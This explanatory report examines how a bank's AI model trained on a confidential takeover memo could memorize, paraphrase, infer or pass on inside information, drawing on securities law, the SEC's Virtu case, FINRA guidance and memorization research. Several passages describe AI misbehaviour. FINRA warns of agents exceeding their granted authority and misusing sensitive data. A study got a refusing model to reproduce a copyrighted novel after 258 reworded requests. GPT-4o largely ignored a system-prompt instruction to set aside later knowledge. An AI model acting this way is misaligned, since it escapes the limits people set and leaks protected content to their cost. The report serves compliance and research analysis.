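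The bank must also not have encouraged, induced or "otherwise influenced" the person who traded. The influence need not come from a natural person. The bank possesses the memo through its deal team, trains the assistant on it and gives the assistant to the trader. The bank could argue persuasively for a clean assistant that every research tool influences traders, so no bank could use the defence if any influence defeated it, but that argument is much less persuasive for an assistant whose valuation rose by 7 dollars because of the memo. Losing the defence would not prove insider dealing, since the bank could still try to rebut the presumption that it used what it knew. The United Kingdom's version of Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 has the same wording in Article 9(1), so the same argument could arise there.

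### The Virtu case

In September 2023 the SEC sued Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer, and its parent, Virtu Financial. Virtu Americas executed orders for large institutional customers and also traded for its own profit. The SEC alleged in *Virtu Financial Inc. and Virtu Americas LLC* (2023) that one database held all the information generated by customers' orders after Virtu Americas executed them. From about January 2018 to the beginning of April 2019, the agency alleged, practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including the traders who worked for the firm's own profit, could open the database with one of two generic usernames and passwords that employees widely knew and frequently shared.

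The records included each customer's name, the security, whether the customer was buying or selling, and the price and volume. The SEC gave the example of a trader who sees that a large institution has been trading all day, guesses that it will follow a similar pattern over the next few days, and trades ahead of its orders to profit. The SEC (2023) said in its press release that Virtu Americas then handled about a quarter of all market orders from American retail investors, although the exposed data in the complaint concerned institutions.

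The SEC also alleged that Virtu told customers only employees who needed the data could see it. Some customers kept sending orders after receiving such assurances and paid significant commissions. According to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025), the SEC alleged that Virtu identified weaknesses in August 2018 but did not fix them until April 2019. The complaint charged both companies with making misleading statements and Virtu Americas with violating section 15(g).

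The SEC did not allege that anyone had traded on the data or, according to Sidley's *U.S. SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023), that anyone had improperly accessed it. Virtu rejected the claims and dismissed the theory as resting on a "temporary hypothetical possibility of access", in a statement that TipRanks' *Virtu Financial announces SEC lawsuit against the company* reproduces. But the SEC also alleged that Virtu did not know which employees were using the database and so could not test for misuse. If that is right, the lack of evidence of misuse is weak evidence that none occurred.

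In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) reports that, at the hearing, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier court decision on section 15(g) directly addressed the issue. The court entered a final judgment on December 2, 2025, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). Without admitting or denying the allegations, Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent injunction against violating section 15(g). The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company. Some commentaries date the settlement to 2023, the year the SEC filed the suit.

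### Virtu as a guide to AI systems

Gesmer expects early AI enforcement to resemble the Virtu case because firms often train AI systems on order flow and execution records, the kind of data that Virtu left exposed. The SEC could bring such a case without solving the hardest problems in insider trading law, such as establishing scienter or tracing a purchase back through a model's weights to a memo. It could ask whether the firm knew what the model had access to, who could use the model and whether anyone checked.

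The similarity to Virtu is closest when an assistant searches the bank's files through a single account that can open everything. The log then records that the assistant opened the memo, but not that a trader's question prompted the search. Because many people share that account, the bank cannot reconstruct who received what unless it also logs users' questions.

The comparison is weaker for a fine-tuned model. Virtu's traders could read exact records from the database, but a model trained on the memo may be unable to reproduce any of it. The SEC might therefore have to show that traders could obtain the confidential information through the model, or at least that the firm should have foreseen that they could. The problem is also harder to correct, because a new password would have helped at Virtu but would not change a model's weights.

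The case also provides little legal authority. A settlement without admissions does not define reasonable controls, and the judge's refusal to dismiss meant only that the SEC could proceed. Gesmer predicts cases about gaps between firms' public statements and their actual controls, but the SEC dropped its allegations of that kind here. National Law Review nevertheless cites the outcome as evidence that the SEC will still pursue failures of policy and procedure under its new leadership. Alston & Bird adds that the SEC's 2026 examination priorities include access controls, data governance and whether firms' stated controls match what they do.

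### FINRA on agents and sensitive data

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American broker-dealers under the SEC's oversight, addresses AI agents more directly. Its *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents working on sensitive data may unintentionally store, disclose or misuse it. They may also act beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and their many steps of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. An agent that carried notes from its work for the deal team into its work for the trading desk could cause all of these problems.

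FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an AI agent's system access and data handling, how to track and limit its actions, and where a person should review them. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. If a bank discovered a memo in its training data, it could use the version record to identify the valuations that came from the affected model.

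Most of FINRA's guidance on AI is advice. FINRA says its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and Rule 3110 already requires firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. The guidance covers sensitive and proprietary information generally, without separate instructions for inside information. It doesn't address whether a bank may fine-tune one assistant on documents from both sides of its information barrier. FINRA also found that its member firms most often use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them, which requires access to the documents even when the work looks harmless.

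### Checking data and AI vendors

The bank can also receive inside information through something it buys. Trading firms have long bought alternative data, such as card transactions or satellite images, and have had to check how the seller obtained it. If a card processor promised to keep a retailer's sales figures confidential and then sold them, a fund that traded on them could be trading on misappropriated information. Michael and colleagues advise firms to record the source of each restricted data set, the terms of the restriction, the securities affected, the people and systems allowed to use it, and the date it arrived. The date matters because old information is less likely to be material.

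Gesmer considers these checks the closest precedent for AI vendors, but expects the task to be far larger and more opaque. A buyer cannot inspect a model's weights, as it could a file of card transactions, to find out whether the model was trained on another bank's deal memo. It has to ask whose confidential data the vendor used, what rights the vendor had to that data, whether several clients share one model, and whether the vendor keeps prompts from the buyer's employees and trains on them.

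Alston & Bird recommend that investment managers ask about information barriers when they take on trading counterparties, and make sure that confidentiality terms work in practice. Virtu's customers had asked such questions, and according to Sidley, the SEC alleged that Virtu made misleading statements, some of them in its answers to customers' due diligence questionnaires. A bank should therefore ask an AI vendor for evidence as well as assurances, such as access logs, records of training data and the right to audit them. Recent amendments to the SEC's Regulation S-P require financial firms to oversee service providers that handle customer information. But the regulation protects consumers' personal data, so it generally wouldn't cover a memo about one company's bid for another. The bank's protection for the memo depends mainly on the contract it negotiates and on whether it sends the vendor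 the document at all.

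## How confidential documents enter a model's weights

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its own assistant on the shared drive instead of sending the memo to an outside vendor. The training software processes the memo like any other file. The model predicts the memo one piece of text, or token, at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. After the words "an offer price of", the correct next token is 52.

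The software then calculates the loss, a measure of how poor the predictions were. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, define it as a sum over all the tokens the model has to predict:

loss = −Σ log (probability the model gave to the correct token)

If the model gave 52 a probability of 2 percent, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. At 90 percent it would add only 0.1. The software works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, a quantity called the gradient, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the update is:

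new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Each training step changes a model's weights very little. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used a learning rate of 0.00001 and processed 64 examples per step, so a memo in their training set would have shared each step that included it with 63 other texts.

One training step barely changes the model's prediction, but fine-tuning often makes several passes over the same files. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that many recent projects do this, and that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 made two to three passes over one curated dataset. In *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents. The models could complete almost none of the documents before training, but over repeated passes they learned to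 reproduce the endings word for word.

### Forty-five exposures

Deal documents get copied and redrafted, so the shared drive might hold five exact copies of the memo, counting email attachments, and ten near-copies, such as earlier drafts and emails that quote most of it. Three training passes over these 15 documents would expose the model to the bid 45 times.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that near-copies explain part of the memorization that researchers had attributed to exact duplicates. *Merlin* (2026) cites that paper's estimate that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much as an exact copy. On that estimate, the bank's total is equivalent to (5 + 10 × 0.8) × 3 = 39 exact exposures.

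Deleting only exact copies of a confidential document would leave much of the problem. In the experiments in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed from the training data passages that models had memorized. Models still completed 40 to 48 percent of those passages when the filter caught only exact 50-token matches, but less than 2 percent when it removed anything that shared five consecutive tokens with them.

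Noor and colleagues measured how such counts affect recall. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, repeated each secret between 1 and 50 times, and made three training passes over the data. They then gave the model the text just before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in its answer. The bank's 15 copies fall between their 10-copy and 20-copy groups, which the models saw 30 and 60 times in total.

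Recovery rates differed widely between four small models. With 10 copies of each secret in the training data, the researchers recovered 64 percent of the secrets from Llama 3.2 1B and 88 percent from Gemma 2 2B, but almost none from Gemma 3 1B. With 20 copies, the rate was 95 percent for Llama, about 8 percent for Gemma 3 and 6 percent for VaultGemma, whose developers had pretrained it with formal privacy protection. With 50 copies, it was 62 percent for Gemma 3 and 46 percent for VaultGemma. To check whether the secrets themselves explained the trend, the researchers retrained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets, varying the number of copies. Recovery rose from zero at one copy to 36 percent at 5 and 90 percent at 10.

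So the bank cannot tell from a count of 45 exposures whether its assistant will reveal the price. It would have to test the model it uses. The experiment also used models with 1 to 2 billion weights, far smaller than a typical research assistant, and secrets unlike a takeover price.

### Why repetition, size and longer prompts raise recall

Every copy of the memo pushes the weights in roughly the same direction, while unrelated documents push them in many directions that partly cancel out. The size of the training set therefore matters as well as the number of copies. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models built for research on memorization, showed that models memorize a password that appears once in a small training set better than one that appears once in a large set. That result comes from pretraining, but it suggests that a model would memorize the memo better from 15 copies in a bank's archive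 than from 15 copies on the open web.

Larger models also memorize more. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on the same data. The memorization rate grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the kind of text. The largest model had 28 times as many weights as the smallest, so it memorized roughly 4 to 16 times as many passages, including 93 to 95 percent of those the smallest had memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports the same pattern for pretraining data, with larger Llama 2 models reproducing more of *The Great Gatsby* than smaller ones. Larger models probably memorize more because they can fit one passage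 without making their predictions on other text worse.

A longer prompt helps because it rules out other continuations. Thousands of documents could contain the words "the offer price is", but the memo's whole opening paragraph fits only the memo and its drafts. Researchers had established the effects of repetition, model size and prompt length by 2022. The effect of prompt length is somewhat reassuring for the bank, because a trader who has never seen the memo cannot type its opening paragraph, although an investigator who has the memo can.

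Email seems riskier than most text. Borkar and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorized only if the model produced the next 50 exactly. After one pass through the fine-tuning data, Pythia 1.4B, another small open model, had memorized 0.015 percent of passages from ordinary web text but 4.6 percent of passages from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Much of that gap probably comes from headers, disclaimers and forwarded text, which appear in thousands of emails and contain no secrets. But a deal memo that bankers forward and quote would be repeated in the same way.

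The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which passages a model would memorize, using only the model's behaviour before fine-tuning. When they removed the 10 percent of passages it ranked most at risk, memorization fell by 41 to 50 percent for code and chatbot conversations, and almost to zero for web text, books and mathematics. A bank could screen its drive this way. But the classifier predicts only word-for-word recall, so a memo that passes the screen could still teach the model about the bid.

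### The format and order of the training files

Two banks could train models on the same 15 copies of a document and get very different results. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted four-digit codes in customer queries and replies, then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on them. They computed the loss only on the reply, which always contained the code. In one version the query also contained the code, and in another they blanked it out of the query.

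When the code was visible in the training queries, the model learned to copy it. After the code had appeared 64 times, the researchers hid it and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. The correct code typically ranked no higher than about 4,350th, which is close to chance. When the training queries hid the code, so that the model had to produce it from the surrounding details, the correct code typically ranked first after 16 appearances.

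If the bank trains its assistant to summarize memos, and the price appears in both the memo and the summary, the training may therefore teach the assistant mainly to copy prices. Training the assistant to predict the memo itself is probably riskier, because it can't copy the first mention of 52 dollars from earlier text. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test training on raw documents, so this is an inference from their result.

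The order of training documents also matters. In Qwen3-1.7B, moving a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth improved its typical rank from about 1,040th to 90th. But many developers lower the learning rate during training, so late documents change the weights less. With such a schedule, early codes typically ranked about 23rd in GPT-OSS-20B, and late codes about 4,000th.

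### Quotation, paraphrase and a shift in opinion

Memorization is most visible when a model quotes text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were on public sale in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, and Grok 3 produced 70 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 96 percent after 258 randomly altered versions of the request. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and produced 4 percent, stopping after the first chapter.

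Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less, and newer models have since replaced all four. A famous novel also appears online in many copies and quotations, unlike a deal memo. The work is still useful to the bank because it shows that a model can refuse to reproduce text that its weights contain. Later fine-tuning can also bring stored text back into a model's answers. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on some books and tested them on others. Fine-tuning raised the share of a test book that they could recover in matching runs of five or more words by 2.5 to more than 15 times.

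A short answer such as "52 dollars a share" needs a comparison before it counts as evidence of memorization, because the model could have guessed the price by assuming a 30 percent premium. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing the probability a model assigns to the training text with the probability it assigns to similar text that it was not trained on. In one of the paper's tests, OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings from unseen Wikipedia text about 24 percent as often as endings from its training data.

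A model can also state a fact in new words without being able to quote the document. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on access control, warns that a model fine-tuned on restricted files can leak them by paraphrase. Different wordings may teach a model a fact better than exact copies do. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding reworded versions of biographies raised a model's recall of the facts in them from 9.7 to 96.6 percent, although it notes that researchers disagree about how much rewording helps. The memo's drafts and emails might therefore make the price easier to recall through ordinary questions, even if each one repeats less of the memo's exact text.

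The hardest effect to detect is a change in the model's other answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), researchers trained a model on one text that featured the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" to describe human skin, polluted water and sand, replacing answers it had previously given with high confidence. A similar spillover could raise the assistant's valuation of the target from 42 to 49 dollars without the assistant mentioning a bid. The experiment did not involve valuations, so this possibility needs its own tests.

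### Facts the model saw only once

The drive may have held only one copy of the memo. Noor and colleagues tested Gemma 2 with 50 fixed secrets, and it recovered none that appeared once, even after three passes. *Position* (2026), a review of research on how models change during training, concludes that true word-for-word memorization requires repetition. It adds that apparent memorization after one exposure is often the reconstruction of a template or a frequent pattern.

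A single exposure can still leave a measurable trace. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to produce reference codes from screenshots in which the codes were blanked out. A code that appeared once typically ranked about 1,160th among 20,000 candidates. When the training set also contained other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times each, the same code rose to about 157th, which is far from recall but much better than chance. A bank's drive would contain many repeated deal documents, so tests on an isolated secret could understate the risk to a secret on such a drive.

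Such traces usually fade as training continues. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) followed single documents through the training of OLMo 2, an open model, and found that most of the signal disappeared. This fading was not visible in a test at the end of training, because early and late documents were about equally detectable. The model had read the late documents more recently, but at a lower learning rate. The *Hubble* experiments likewise showed that models can forget sensitive text if it does not keep appearing in their training data.

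A model can forget a fact in this sense and still retain a trace of it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracked facts that a model could no longer state after it had learned newer ones. When training had repeated a fact in the same wording, that wording kept about 69 percent of its original gain in probability. The bank's assistant might similarly fail every direct question about the bid while the memo still influences it.

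An assistant might also learn more from one memo about a household name than from one about an obscure manufacturer. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models learned updated facts about frequently mentioned names for a time but learned little about rare ones. In one test, recall of facts peaked after three to five passes over the documents and then collapsed, although the model's general prediction of the documents kept improving before levelling off.

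### Inferring the takeover after the memo is gone

Removing every version of the memo would still leave other records of the deal. A model can sometimes infer a fact that appears in no document by combining hints scattered across its training data, an ability called out-of-context reasoning.

The clearest demonstration is the hidden-cities experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). The researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or compass direction between each labelled city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized. The model made one pass over 5,045 examples per hidden city, none of which named the city.

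Many distances together identify Paris, though no single one does. Because the model had already learned where Paris is, it can predict all those distances well during training if its weights represent City 50337 as Paris. When the researchers asked for the city's name, the model gave the right one 56 percent of the time on average. It could also often pick a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. It answered without the distances in its context and without writing out any reasoning. A model without this fine-tuning essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in its context.

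The bank's equivalent of "City 50337" would be the deal's code name. Travel records might show bankers on that project flying repeatedly to the town where the target is based. Billing records could connect the project to the bidder. The log of a data room, the secure site where a company shares documents with a buyer, could show a burst of work on the target's industry. An assistant fine-tuned on these records might associate the code name with the target and raise its estimate of the probability of a takeover.

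This is an inference from the hidden-city experiment, which differs greatly from a real deal. The researchers designed thousands of consistent examples around one unknown, whereas a deal might produce a few dozen records among millions of irrelevant ones. They thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex reasoning that realistic cases require, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) also reports limited success. GPT-4o was trained on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots and later shown sample replies. It could identify the chatbot that always answered in German, but struggled to name the other two. Today's models are much stronger, so these failures offer little reassurance. The cautious course is to remove a deal's travel, billing and data-room records from the training set along with the memo.

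### Distillation and subliminal learning

A model can also learn from another model through distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. The student trains on either text that the teacher writes or the probabilities, called soft labels, that the teacher gives to each possible next token. The bank might distil its fine-tuned assistant into a smaller, cheaper model for the trading desk, and assume that the student contains nothing from the memo because it never trained on it.

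If the teacher's text mentions the bid, the student can learn about it from that text, and a search for the target's name might catch the problem. Distillation can also reduce memorization. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students memorized less than models of the same size fine-tuned directly on the same data.

Searching the text does not protect against subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

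Blank and colleagues explain the effect through a steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts a model's internal activity in one direction. Telling the teacher model to love an animal shifts its activity in this way and slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar shift. In their experiments, undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its preference for the animal. They argue that the effect does not pass between different models because each represents concepts differently.

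Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether the teacher and student must start from the same weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that they must, because the signal depends on accidental connections inside the model. As evidence, they report that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. But they always derived the teacher and student from the same model, so they did not directly test whether shared starting weights are necessary.

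Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small open models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. For each setting, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
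|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These counts were far above what chance would produce, so the effect does not require a shared starting point, at least for small models and animal preferences. But a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger and more reliable. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the case in which teacher and student share a base model. This case is also more likely at a bank that builds several assistants from one vendor's model.

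All four studies measured traits, mostly a liking for some animal, whereas a takeover price is a specific fact. The closest evidence about facts comes from Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They had a teacher model memorize random data, which has no pattern that would let anyone work out a missing item. They then trained student models on the teacher's soft labels for only part of that data. The students still learned something about the withheld items, and in some cases got all of them right, because enough soft labels let them reproduce the teacher's behaviour on every input.

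Memorized content can therefore pass through soft labels to a student that never saw it. But the experiment used artificial data, and neither it nor the animal studies show that a price or a company's name can pass between language models through unrelated text. Until someone tests this, the bank has good reason to treat a student as contaminated if its teacher was, especially if the student was trained on soft labels.

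### When vendors train on what customers type

A banker who pastes the memo into an outside chatbot may be giving it to a company that trains models. In late 2025, the main American providers had different terms for personal and business accounts. OpenAI could train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts, and Google could use those in its personal Gemini app, unless the user opted out. Anthropic asked personal users of Claude to choose whether to allow training. All three promised not to train on data from their paid business services by default. Providers revise these terms, so the bank needs to check the current version for each product its employees use.

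Even if the vendor trains on the conversation, the model may memorize little of the memo. It would be one text in a very large training set, and the *Hubble* results suggest that such dilution weakens memorization. Also, if the vendor trains only on the chatbot's replies, and a reply repeats a price from the pasted memo, the model may learn to copy prices from the conversation without memorizing this one, as in the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

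The bank can't count on either form of protection. Forty bankers might paste versions of the same memo into the chatbot, and the vendor might use their conversations in a small fine-tuning set rather than a vast pretraining one. A banker might also ask the chatbot to "draft the offer letter", then correct its guessed price from $50 to $52 in the next message. If the vendor trains on an improved reply to the first request, the reply contains the correct price but the request doesn't. Memorization was strongest under this arrangement in those experiments.

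## Whether remembered facts change a model's forecasts

The assistant might memorize something about the bid and still value the target at 42 dollars. Memorization matters to the trading desk only if it changes the answers traders read. Testing this directly would require real deal memos, which banks cannot give to researchers. The best available evidence comes from studies of lookahead bias, in which a model seems better at forecasting than it is because its training data already contained the outcome.

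Before investing money in a trading strategy, a firm usually runs a backtest, which applies the strategy to past data to see what it would have earned. Suppose an analyst backtests a current model by giving it the news from one day in March 2020 and asking which shares will rise the next day. The model's training data included later articles, many of which reported what those shares did. If those articles improve its predictions, the forecast has been influenced by facts in the model's weights that were not in the prompt. The memo could influence the assistant's valuation in the same way.

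Studies of lookahead bias can show that remembered facts change forecasts, but they probably overstate what a single memo would do. Newspapers, websites and databases have repeated past prices many thousands of times, while the memo exists in 15 copies and near-copies on one drive. The bid is also recent, so no later commentary repeats it. And an article about a price rise states the outcome, while the model would have to infer from the plan in the memo that the shares are worth more.

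### What GPT-4o remembered about markets

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023. They asked it for the S&P 500 share index's closing level on every trading day from January 1990 to September 2023, giving it only the name of the index and the date. Its answers were off by 0.61 percent on average. For days after the training cutoff, the average error was 16.9 percent, and the model gave no answer for about one day in six.

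Recall was weaker for individual companies, especially small ones. Over roughly the last ten years before the cutoff, the average error in recalled month-end share prices was 3.2 percent for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2 percent for the smallest fifth. This fits the finding that models memorize repeated information better, since the press writes far more about large companies. A model would therefore retain little public information about a little-known target, although the bank's own drive might contain a great deal about it.

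### Instructions and masking

Many researchers who backtest language models tell them to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked it about US economic growth in later quarters. When only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) set this limit, the model correctly classified growth as above or below 2.5 percent for 98 percent of the post-2010 quarters it answered, about the same as for earlier quarters. For the few quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time.

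The instruction had more effect when the user's message repeated it. The model then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and its accuracy on the other 13 fell to 69 percent. It may have partly followed the instruction, but it is unclear from these figures whether the model had stopped using what it remembered or was only giving worse answers. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a more recent estimate that a model under such an instruction still falls 52 percent short of true ignorance. *Total Recall* (2025), a Federal Reserve paper, reports that a model asked about any given day is also likely to treat some economic figures as available before their release.

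The other common precaution is masking, in which researchers replace company names, dates and numbers with placeholders so that the model cannot connect the text to facts it remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. GPT-4o still named the company in 66 percent of calls by large firms and 31 percent of calls by small ones. It identified every Apple call and nearly always gave the right quarter. The model identified companies less often from shorter texts. Given one masked headline about a company in the largest tenth by size, it named the company 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for random guessing.

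Neither precaution suits the bank very well. The bank could instruct the assistant to disregard confidential deals, but it couldn't tell from the answers whether the instruction had worked. It cannot mask the target's name in a trader's question, because the trader wants to know about that company.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also formally prove a more general claim. Suppose a model correctly "forecasts" growth in 2015 from data for 2014. It may have reasoned well, or it may have recalled the answer. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have lacked skill, or it may have imitated a forecaster of the period while the right answer remained in its weights. Because every answer has two possible explanations, nobody can separate skill from recall within the training window by looking at the model's output. The researchers show that the same problem applies when developers fine-tune a model to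 forget later events, unless someone can check what has changed inside it. They therefore accept as evidence of skill only forecasts about events after the cutoff and forecasts from models whose training stopped before the events.

They add that a failed recall test proves little, because another prompt might bring out the same fact. Their example is less convincing than the argument. The average error for Nvidia's share price fell from 24 to 9 percent when the prompt included the two previous months' prices, but a model could make a fair guess from those prices without remembering the right answer.

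The proof still allows statistical evidence. If researchers accept some assumptions about how memory affects a forecast, they can test across thousands of forecasts whether a model is more accurate where it remembers more.

### Lookahead Propensity

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a paper they revised in June 2026, measure recall separately from the forecast. They give Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before it produces a word, it assigns a probability to each of the three answers, and the researchers read off these probabilities. They define Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, as

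LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". The query contains no news, so whatever makes the model commit must come from training. LAP measures how firmly the model answers, not whether it is right.

The researchers' clearest case is Kodak. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a government loan of 765 million dollars to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares traded up by as much as 318 percent. Asked only about Kodak on July 29, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed it a headline about the loan and asked whether the news was good or bad for the share price. The model answered "good" with full confidence and explained that the loan improved Kodak's prospects, without mentioning the price jump. A trader would see the same kind of answer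 if the model's memory of the jump had influenced it. The case does not prove that this happened, because the headline itself said that Kodak's shares had tripled, and a model with no memory of the event would probably have given the same answer.

To test for an effect across many companies, Gao and colleagues collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The model rated each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and the researchers compared this signal with the share's return on the next trading day. They assume that a contaminated forecast has two parts:

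forecast = what the news implies + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the news. L is the strength of the model's memory of that outcome, which LAP measures, and γ is the model's tendency to use such memories when it forecasts. If γ is zero, the model may remember a great deal without any effect on its forecasts. If γ is positive, its signal should predict returns better where LAP is high. The researchers test this with a regression:

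return = φ × signal + η × LAP + δ × (signal × LAP) + firm effect + date effect + error

Here φ is the effect of the signal when the model remembers nothing, and δ is the extra effect when LAP is 1. The firm effects remove constant differences between companies, and the date effects remove daily changes common to all companies.

With the signal alone in the regression, each one-step improvement, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. With LAP included, this difference was 0.141 points when LAP was 0 and 0.303 points when LAP was 1. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 points to the difference, about a third of the original 0.21. LAP had a smaller effect when the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending. The same increase in LAP strengthened that signal by about 12 percent.

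LAP seems to capture real memories. When the model was queried without the news, its P(up) minus P(down) predicted returns by itself in the half of the sample with higher LAP. In the other half, the estimate was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out an effect. LAP also fell sharply at the training cutoff. About 23 percent of queries about earlier dates had a LAP of at least 0.95, while all 7,806 queries about 2024 had a LAP below 0.0001.

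Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction between the signal and LAP after the cutoff, as their theory predicts. But LAP hardly varied in 2024, so the regression was very unlikely to detect one. The signal remained useful in 2024, when each step corresponded to 0.436 points, about twice as much as before the cutoff. The model could therefore get information from headlines about events it had never seen.

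The results before the cutoff could also reflect more informative headlines rather than memory. Shares that move sharply attract more coverage, so a model is more likely to recall what happened to them. If headlines also predict returns better on days with sharp moves, the signal would look stronger where LAP is high even if the model had no memory of the outcome. To rule this out, researchers need a model that can read the headline but was never trained on the later coverage.

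### Models with dated training data

Some of the same researchers built such models for *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), training twelve from scratch with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text that a crawler had collected by the model's cutoff. People or recent models write ordinary instruction data, so it could have leaked later knowledge into the models. The team therefore built question-and-answer pairs for each year almost entirely from words in that year's documents.

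The study used news headlines from 2014 to 2024, covering 61,290 company-day pairs. In the clean test, a model whose training data ended the year before rated each headline, so the 2018 model rated headlines from 2019. In the biased test, the 2024 model rated every headline.

| | Clean test | Biased test |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day return per standard deviation of the signal | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |
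| Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the signal | 3.20 | 3.65 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return, above that of a safe asset, divided by its volatility. On these figures, knowledge of later years raised the measured effect by 4.7 basis points, or about a sixth. Yan and colleagues put more weight on another number, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. It comes from a regression that splits the biased signal into two parts:

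return = β₁ × clean signal + β₂ × (biased signal − clean signal) + firm and date effects + error

The premium of 26.4 basis points is the effect of the difference between the two signals, and it is highly significant. The coefficient β₂ shows whether the 2024 model's rating adds anything once the clean rating is known. A second rating can add something without lookahead bias. Two analysts who read the same headlines and make different mistakes would each improve on the other's rating, even if neither knew the future. Some of the premium may come from combining two ratings in this way, so the result doesn't mean that lookahead bias nearly doubled the return from 28.3 basis points. A comparison between two clean models would show how much of the premium comes from combining ratings.

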